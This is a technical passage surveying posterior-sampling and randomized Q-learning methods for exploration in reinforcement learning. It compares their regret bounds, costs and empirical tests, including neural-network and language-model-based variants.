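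Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about 283,000 in this example, compared with 28,000 for the minimax rate. The bound falls below the trivial limit HK only after H³SA = 80,000 episodes. Goo and Hong's Bayesian bound for PSRL matches the minimax rate in its leading term.

Agrawal and colleagues also sketch a version whose noise depends on the estimated variance of the next state's value. This improves the rate by a factor of √H, to H√(HSAT), but the proof adds a term of order √(H⁹S³A³), which is about 23 million in the running example. According to Agrawal and colleagues, a 2021 variant of optimistic Q-learning already attains H√(SAT), which closes the whole gap.

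### How much work the learner does

In the example with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, one plan takes a billion multiplications. PSQL's work per step depends mainly on J. The algorithm sets

J = log(SAT/δ) / log(4/(4 − p₁)), with p₁ = 0.159 − δ − δ/H.

For a million episodes, T is 100 million. With δ = 0.001, the numerator is 34.5 and the denominator is 0.0402, so J is 859. The proof of optimism needs only about 150 samples, because it uses a less conservative formula.

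At each step, the learner draws 10 values to choose an action, compares 10 totals to find â, and draws 859 values for the target. This takes about 88,000 operations per episode, roughly 1/11,000 of the number needed to compute a plan. The number of states affects the work only through the logarithm in J.

All J draws come from the same Gaussian, so an implementation can reduce the work further by drawing their maximum directly. If U is uniform between 0 and 1, the maximum has the same distribution as the mean plus Φ⁻¹(U^(1/J)) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. This replaces 859 draws with one and brings the total to roughly 2,000 operations per episode, about the same as for PSQL*.

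PSQL also needs much less memory. It stores a million means and a million counts, while a model whose dynamics change from step to step has a billion entries.

PSQL saves computation but has a weaker guarantee. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its bound in this example becomes informative after H³SA = 10 billion episodes, compared with S²AH = 1 billion for Goo and Hong's bound for PSRL with changing dynamics. With a fast simulator, PSQL's faster updates may more than make up for this, but where episodes are slow and few, a learner that plans will make better use of its data.

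### Why fresh draws at every step are safe here

A learner that redraws a whole model at every step wanders around the middle of the chain described earlier and takes exponentially long to reach an end. PSQL redraws action values at every step, yet its regret bound is polynomial in every tabular MDP, including the chain. Agrawal and colleagues don't discuss this contrast, so the following explanation is an inference from their proof.

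A freshly drawn model also gives each action a Q-value that reflects everything that may follow, so sampling Q-values instead of models is not enough by itself. What the learner keeps from one step to the next matters more. Suppose a learner that redraws its model at every step has moved one step to the right of the middle and has nine steps left. The right end is nine steps away and the left end eleven, so it can reach only the right end. Half of the redrawn models put the reward at the left end, and these give the learner no reason to keep going right.

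PSQL's stored mean for moving right comes from optimistic targets, which carry uncertainty back from later steps much as RLSVI's noise does. Uncertainty about the reward at the right end therefore raises the stored means all along the chain, and they stay high until the learner has visited the end and observed the reward. A new sample can still make the learner turn back on any one attempt, but the stored means still favor moving right.

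The proof does not require the draws at different steps to be consistent. At each step, it compares the optimistic value of the state with the sample the learner acted on, and the standard deviation of the played action bounds the gap. If an unlucky draw leads the learner to a poor action, the learner still gains data about an uncertain action.

PSQL* has a weaker form of this mechanism. The largest of several noisy draws is on average higher than the largest mean, so PSQL*'s targets also tend to be too high, but not reliably enough for the existing proof to apply.

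A polynomial bound can still take many episodes to become informative. For the ten-step chain, which has 21 states, PSQL's bound becomes informative after about 42,000 episodes, while the learner that redraws models needs 512 on average to reach an end. With 50 steps on either side of the middle, PSQL's bound takes about 25 million episodes to become informative, and the learner that redraws models needs about 560 trillion on average to reach an end.

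### RandQL: random learning rates

Tiapkin and colleagues removed planning differently, starting from PSRL's posterior over next-state probabilities. Their algorithm, RandQL, draws the learning rate at random from a Beta distribution instead of adding noise to the Q-values.

Suppose the learner has an optimistic initial estimate of 3 for some Q-value and then sees targets of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. It draws learning rates from Beta(1, 1), Beta(1, 2) and Beta(1, 3), and the draws might be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The estimate moves from 3 to 1.68, then to 1.24, then to 1.06. The final estimate is a weighted average of the initial estimate and the three targets, with weights of 0.168, 0.252, 0.18 and 0.4.

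These four weights follow a Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1) distribution. PSRL also produces such weights when it samples a row of next-state probabilities, if its prior counts as one imaginary transition to a very good state. RandQL therefore gets the effect of a sampled row without storing the row. However, PSRL averages next-state values that it recomputes for each new sample, while RandQL averages targets that stay as they were at the time of the visit.

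These learning rates average 1/(n + 1) at visit n, so they give old targets too much weight, as a rate of 1/n does. RandQL draws its rates from Beta(H, n), which has a mean of H/(n + H), but then the optimistic initial estimate loses its weight too quickly. With H = 10, its expected weight after ten visits is about 1 in 185,000. RandQL therefore mixes some of the optimistic value back into every target. PSQL overwrites its initial mean on the first visit, but it keeps exploring because the spread of its Gaussians shrinks only like 1/√n.

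RandQL has no regret bound. The version with a bound, Staged-RandQL, divides the visits to each state-action pair into stages, each longer than the last by a factor of about 1 + 1/H. It keeps J temporary estimates with independent random learning rates and resets them to the optimistic value at the start of each stage. At the end of the stage, the largest of the J becomes the Q-value that the learner uses both for acting and for building targets. Its regret is at most of order H²√(SAT) + H³SA, up to logarithms, so the leading term matches PSQL's. (The paper writes √(H⁵SAT) because its T counts episodes.)

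Staged-RandQL takes the largest of J values for both purposes without an exponential loss, so Agrawal and colleagues' objection to multiple samples does not apply to every form of randomized Q-learning.

Another variant, Sampled-RandQL, picks one of the J tables of Q-values at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The targets for each table come from that table's own values. This variant is the closest to PSRL because it keeps one sample for a whole episode, though it never plans. It has no regret bound either.

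### A gap in the proof, and faster updates

Wang, Xu and Chi (2025), in *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning*, found a mistake in the original proof for Staged-RandQL. The proof treated each target's weight as independent of the earlier ones, but the weights add up to 1, so the first three of the four weights above determine the last. They repaired the proof by analysing the weights in reverse order, and the bound did not change.

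Stages also make the learner slow to react. With H = 10, a stage that begins after 10,000 visits lasts about 1,000 more, and the learner ignores everything it sees until the stage ends. Wang and colleagues designed RandomizedQ to avoid this. It keeps a second set of estimates, updated with faster random learning rates, and after every visit it mixes the largest of them with the staged estimate. The regret bound is again H²√(SAT). In the theorem, however, the fast part has a weight of only 1/(√L + 1), where L is roughly the length of the stage. For a stage of 1,000 visits this is about 3%, so the staged estimate still gets most of the weight.

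Wang and colleagues also proved the first logarithmic regret bound for Q-learning that explores by sampling. If every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least Δ, the expected regret is at most of order H⁶SA/Δ times the fifth power of a logarithm. In the running example with Δ = 0.1, this is 800 million even without the logarithmic factor, so the bound is informative only after at least 80 million episodes.

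The table compares the methods in the 1,000-state example, for a million episodes with δ = 0.001 and dynamics that may change from step to step.

| Method | Numbers stored | Work per episode | Leading regret term |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRL | 1 billion | 1 billion Gamma draws and 1 billion multiplications | H√(SAT), Bayesian |
| PSQL | 2 million | 88,000 operations, or about 2,000 if it draws the maximum directly | H²√(SAT), worst-case |
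| PSQL* | 2 million | about 2,000 operations | no bound |
| Staged-RandQL | about 430 million | 43,000 Beta draws and as many updates | H²√(SAT), worst-case |

Staged-RandQL needs far more memory than PSQL because it stores J temporary estimates for every Q-value, and the theorem sets J to 427 here. PSQL can discard its J draws once it has computed the target. The difference was smaller in Tiapkin and colleagues' tests on small environments, which used only ten estimates per Q-value.

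Tiapkin and colleagues also extended their method to continuous states. The learner covers the space of states and actions with small balls and keeps one set of estimates for each ball, assuming nearby points have similar rewards and transitions. If the space has dimension d, the regret grows like K^((d+1)/(d+2)). For two state variables and one action variable, this is K^0.8. Halving the average regret per episode then takes 32 times as many episodes, compared with four times under a √K bound.

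## Testing whether an implementation explores

Regret bounds seldom apply to the code that people run. Some theorems require noise many times larger than any possible return, so implementations use far less, and most of the proofs do not cover neural networks. Implementers therefore have to test by experiment whether their learner explores.

### Chains of growing length

The standard test is a chain in which only one long sequence of correct moves leads to a reward. The tester runs the learner on chains of several lengths, with several random seeds for each, and records the learning time, the number of episodes the learner needs to reach a fixed level of regret. In the 2017 chain experiments described earlier, Osband and Van Roy counted the episodes until the average regret per episode since the start of the run fell to 0.1.

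Testing at a single length reveals little about how learning time grows with the number of states, N. With 10 states, a learner that needs N³ episodes takes 1,000, and one that needs 2^N takes 1,024. With 20 states they take 8,000 and about a million, and with 40 they take 64,000 and about a trillion. On a plot of learning time against length with logarithmic scales on both axes, polynomial growth gives a straight line whose slope is the exponent, while exponential growth bends upwards.

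Osband and Van Roy tested chains of 2 to 100 states, using ten seeds and up to ten million episodes per run. PSRL learned the best policy in every run. Its Bayesian bound did not guarantee this, because such chains almost never occur under a uniform prior.

A few details can spoil the test:

- The threshold must be well below what the best policy earns. If the best policy earns only 0.1 per episode, a learner that never finds the reward passes at once.
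- The average includes the early failures. A learner that earns nothing for 100 episodes and then always follows the best policy, worth 1 per episode, reaches an average regret of 0.1 only at episode 1,000.
- Runs that never reach the threshold must stay in the results, since dropping them makes an unreliable learner look fast. Ten seeds are also few. A learner that fails in 10% of runs will show no failure in ten runs 35% of the time.
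- The action that moves right should differ at random from state to state. Otherwise a learner that picks the same action in every tie may walk to the reward without exploring.
- An ε-greedy learner should run on the same chains. If it succeeds too, the chains are too easy.

### PSRL against optimistic algorithms

In 2013, Osband and colleagues compared PSRL with the optimistic algorithm UCRL2 on RiverSwim, the six-state chain with a current, and on random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions. They ran each test once with 20-step episodes and once without resets. The table gives total regret over 10,000 steps, from 20 simulations.

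| Environment | PSRL | UCRL2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs, 20-step episodes | 10,400 | 59,200 | 5.7 |
| Random MDPs, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 | 15 |
| RiverSwim, 20-step episodes | 69 | 1,260 | 18 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 | 34 |

The random MDPs were drawn from PSRL's prior, which favours PSRL. (Mean rewards under that prior can exceed 1, so regret can exceed the number of steps.) RiverSwim was not, yet PSRL's advantage was larger there. In another test on RiverSwim, PSRL still learned quickly with a misspecified prior.

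UCRL2 may have lost partly because its theoretical confidence sets are too wide. Osband and Van Roy tested this on the chains in 2017 by shrinking the confidence sets of several algorithms to as little as 1% of their original size. Smaller sets sometimes reduced regret, but learning time still grew at the same rate with chain length. With the smallest sets, some runs may never have found the best policy.

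In the test of value estimates after 1,000 episodes described earlier, UCRL2's estimates also rose far above the true value as the number of steps grew, while PSRL's stayed stable. Running this check on a new implementation requires only a fixed set of data and an environment whose true value is known.

Overestimates do no harm if they are equal for all actions, so Osband and Van Roy then added a second action to these tests that reaches a rewarding state with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. The algorithms with the loosest estimates also had high regret in this version. BOLT, which adds imaginary favourable data to each estimate, sometimes became confident too early, and its regret then grew in proportion to the number of episodes. A version of PSRL that takes the best of several samples performed almost the same as PSRL with one sample but needed more computation.

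These comparisons predate or leave out UCBVI, which PSRL beat in the small 2022 grid-world test described earlier.

### Q-learning with tuned constants

The 2026 conference version of the PSQL paper has a more recent comparison. Agrawal and colleagues tested PSQL*, the single-sample variant without a regret bound, against the optimistic Q-learning algorithm of 2018, RLSVI and Staged-RandQL. They used two kinds of environment, with 32 steps per episode:

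- a chain of 7 to 14 states, where each move goes in the chosen direction with a probability between 0.7 and 0.95 and otherwise in the opposite direction
- a 4 × 4 grid with randomly placed holes that end the episode, where the agent moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways.

The agent gets a reward only at the goal, and the reward is smaller the later the agent arrives. The results are averages over ten random instances of each environment. PSQL* had the lowest regret and varied least between runs. PSQL, the version with the regret bound, had higher regret than PSQL*, but all three randomized methods had lower regret than optimistic Q-learning.

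Agrawal and colleagues found that every algorithm was sensitive to the constant in its bonus or noise, and they tuned these constants for the two environments. For PSQL and PSQL*, the standard deviation after n visits was 0.14/√n times the highest possible return. For a run of 10,000 episodes, PSQL's theorem would require a standard deviation about 1,300 times as large, so the experiment does not test the algorithm that the theorem describes. They kept two of Staged-RandQL's settings from its original paper but gave it a tighter initial estimate that suits these rewards.

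Because the constants were tuned on the same environments used to report results, the results show how well each method can do with a well-tuned constant, but not how well it would do with that constant on a new task. It would be fairer to tune on some environments and report results on others. For chains, you can tune at one length and keep the constant fixed as the length grows.

The environments are also too small to test deep exploration. An agent that chooses left or right at random, and stays in place if it chooses left at the left end, would reach the goal in about 38% of episodes on a chain of 7 states and about 2% on the longest chain, which has 14. Tests like this can reveal bugs and large differences in the constants that regret bounds omit. With a single episode length and at most 16 states, they cannot show how regret grows with H or S, and the bounds for these methods differ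 in their dependence on H and S.

### Signs of failure

The table lists the usual causes of a failed run, what each tends to look like, and how to test for it.

| Cause | What the runs look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Noise too small | some seeds learn quickly, while others settle early on a poor policy and their regret rises in a straight line | increase the noise and see whether fewer seeds fail |
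| Noise too large | regret rises almost in a straight line for a long time in every seed, and the agent keeps trying all actions | reduce the noise and see whether the curve flattens sooner |
| Resampling too often | good results in bandits and on short chains, but learning time explodes on longer ones | keep each sample for a whole episode |
| Wrong prior | the agent avoids part of the environment, and its rewards match what its samples predict | start from a flatter prior |
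| Approximate samples too narrow | the same as for noise that is too small, even with a suitable prior | compare with exact sampling on a small problem |

Total regret alone can't distinguish the first two causes, because both make it grow linearly. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) distinguishes them with two statistics from earlier work on bandits. A *suffix failure* at round t means the agent never plays the best arm from round t to the end of the run. If many runs have suffix failures early, the agent is settling too soon. The second statistic is the share of rounds in which the agent has played its least-used arm, multiplied by the number of arms, so it equals 1 if the agent plays all arms equally often. If this statistic stays high late in the run, the agent is exploring too much.

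Bandits are a good first test because they have one step per episode, so neither planning nor the resampling schedule can cause a failure. If a learner passes on bandits but fails on chains, the likely cause is planning or the resampling schedule.

The posterior sampling lemma provides a more precise check on the sampler. The tester draws an environment from the prior, runs the learner for a fixed number of episodes, and then draws 19 models from the learner's posterior. If the sampler is exact, the true environment is statistically indistinguishable from the 19 samples. Its optimal value should therefore be the highest or lowest of the 20 values in about one run in ten, or about 20 of 200 runs. If this happens in 60 of the 200 runs, the samples are too narrowly spread or centered in the wrong place. The check can't detect a wrong prior, because the test environments come from that same prior.

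PSRL works with a wide range of vague priors. On a chain of 10 states, Osband and Van Roy varied the prior's Dirichlet parameters and, separately, the assumed reward noise over several orders of magnitude. The only problem came when the assumed noise was almost zero. The learner then gave too much weight to its first few observations, and some runs failed.

An exact implementation should also fail the bandit test in which an extra arm reveals which arm is best, because Thompson sampling never plays the revealing arm. Arumugam and Griffiths saw the same behavior in their version, which uses language models. A learner that plays the revealing arm may explore well, but it is not doing Thompson sampling.

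### Ensembles of neural networks

Many neural-network versions sample a value function instead of a model. The best-known is bootstrapped DQN (2016), which applies ensemble sampling to the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by Q-learning. Each member of the ensemble estimates the Q-values from a different random subset of the data. A 2018 version adds a fixed random function to each estimate so that the estimates still disagree where there are no data. This function plays the same role as the random prior draw in RLSVI.

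An ensemble with few members gives samples that are too narrow. Suppose that an exact posterior sample would send the learner towards a distant reward 5% of the time. If the ensemble has ten independent members, there is a 60% chance that none of them would. PSRL draws a new sample in every episode, so it would first head for the reward after 20 episodes on average, whereas an ensemble with no such member would not do so until new data changed one of its members.

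Ishfaq and colleagues tested bootstrapped DQN on chains of 25, 50, 75 and 100 states, with 20 seeds for each length. One end of the chain gave a reward of 0.001 and the other gave 1. Their own method, which samples Q-values with noisy gradient steps, maintained its performance as the chains grew, but the scores of bootstrapped DQN and of Noisy-Net, which adds learned noise to the network's weights, dropped quickly.

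Each run lasted 100,000 steps, or about 2,900 episodes on the shortest chain and 900 on the longest, so the learners had fewer episodes on the harder problems. The researchers measured the final score instead of the learning time, so a low score on the longest chain could mean that a method needed twice as many episodes or a billion times as many. The experiment shows which method learns fastest within this limit, but not whether learning time grows polynomially or exponentially with chain length.

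The regret bound for linear MDPs does not cover the neural version. The theorem can require hundreds of thousands of gradient steps, but the experiments used four on the chains and one on Atari games. They also replaced plain gradient steps with a version of Adam, a standard optimizer for neural networks. The Atari results depended strongly on one of that optimizer's settings.

### Posterior sampling with a learned model

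*Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sasso, Conserva and Rauber, 2023) came closer to PSRL itself. Its algorithm, PSDRL, learns a model of the environment from images. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and another predicts the next list and the reward. PSDRL treats all but the last layer of the second network as fixed features and applies Bayesian linear regression to the last layer. The posterior over that layer is then Gaussian, so PSDRL can sample a new last layer, and with it a new model, at regular intervals.

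Solving each sampled model exactly is not feasible, so PSDRL trains a value network on the model's predictions. Sasso and colleagues identified two opposite problems with this approach:

- *Recency bias.* The posterior depends only on the transitions still in memory, so old lessons can disappear. PSDRL keeps its value network from one sample to the next, which preserves some of what it learned earlier.
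- *Status quo bias.* A network that carries over from sample to sample may change too little, so the agent keeps behaving as before. PSDRL therefore uses the new model to predict the result of each action, and only then consults the value network.

Starting with a new value network for every sample gave worse results, even with four times as many training updates, which raised total computation by about 60%.

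PSDRL was tested on 55 Atari games, with three seeds and a million steps per game, after the competing methods were tuned on six of the games. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a professional player, PSDRL's median score was 23%. DreamerV2, a leading model-based method without posterior sampling, had 18%, bootstrapped DQN with random priors had 7%, and another method that samples value functions had 0%. DreamerV2 had a higher mean than PSDRL, 100% against 58%, but a few very high scores can dominate a mean.

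The most useful test of whether PSDRL explores replaced its sampling with ε-greedy exploration and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. On Freeway, where rewards are rare, PSDRL quickly learned the best policy. The ε-greedy agent that slowly reduced its random moves learned much later, and the one that quickly reduced them settled on a worse policy. This comparison isolates the effect of sampling, whereas a high Atari score by itself could come from a good network.

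PSDRL has no regret bound. It ignores uncertainty about every layer except the last, plans only approximately, and assumes that the environment is deterministic. Sasso and colleagues also expect it to perform poorly where rewards are very rare, because such tasks need a larger memory, longer planning and less frequent resampling.

### Language models as the sampler

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* presents the text-based version of PSRL described earlier, which comes from a 2025 paper by Arumugam and Griffiths. They used separate language models as the sampler, the acting model and the updater.

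The first test was a bandit with one arm that succeeds 60% of the time and four that succeed 40% of the time. The result depended on the sampler's temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is. At temperatures up to 1, the samples often favoured the arm with the most successes so far, so the agent behaved almost greedily. At 1.2, the agent explored much like exact Thompson sampling and had lower regret over 100 rounds. The lower regret doesn't show that it explores better, because a greedy learner can also do well in a short run, and there were only 20 runs.

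A version of RiverSwim with three states and six steps was harder. With GPT-4o as the language model, regret grew almost in a straight line. With o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, it was about as low as for ordinary PSRL. But when the researchers added a single state and lengthened the episode to 20 steps, regret became linear again. They traced the failures to several errors:

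- The sampler kept giving noticeable probability to transitions that never happen.
- The acting model chose badly even when the sampled description was accurate, because it did not look far enough ahead.
- In the earlier runs with GPT-4o, the updater occasionally dropped a transition from the summary, which could stop learning altogether.

These language models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so the result may not hold today. The procedure still applies. A test with only three states would have missed the problem.

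The design did better in deterministic tasks that a table can't easily represent. In one, the agent had eight attempts to find a code of three different digits, out of 720 possibilities. In another, it had six attempts to guess a five-letter word, as in the game Wordle. The agent received feedback after every digit or letter. In both tasks, the PSRL design had lower regret than three other designs for language agents. The best of these had no statistically significant advantage over the PSRL design with GPT-4o, even when given a stronger reasoning model.

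In a test on customer complaints, GPT-4o wrote the prior as a list of possible causes with probabilities, and the true cause was sometimes missing from the list. PSRL cannot recover from a prior that is wrong in this way. When the researchers made sure the list included the true cause, but still let GPT-4o choose the probability of that cause, the agent did far better than the other designs.

No regret bound covers these language-model agents, and cost limits the experimental evidence. The researchers shortened RiverSwim to save money and ran each experiment with these agents only 10 to 40 times, compared with 1,000 times for ordinary PSRL.

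*Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) extends the idea to robots that follow written instructions. Different prompts make the same robot behave differently, so the learner samples a prompt, whereas PSRL samples a model and solves it. This removes the need to plan in a sampled model. A vision-language model then uses the robot's attempts to revise the distribution of prompts. But the method is only analogous to PSRL, and the guarantees for exact posterior sampling do not apply to it.
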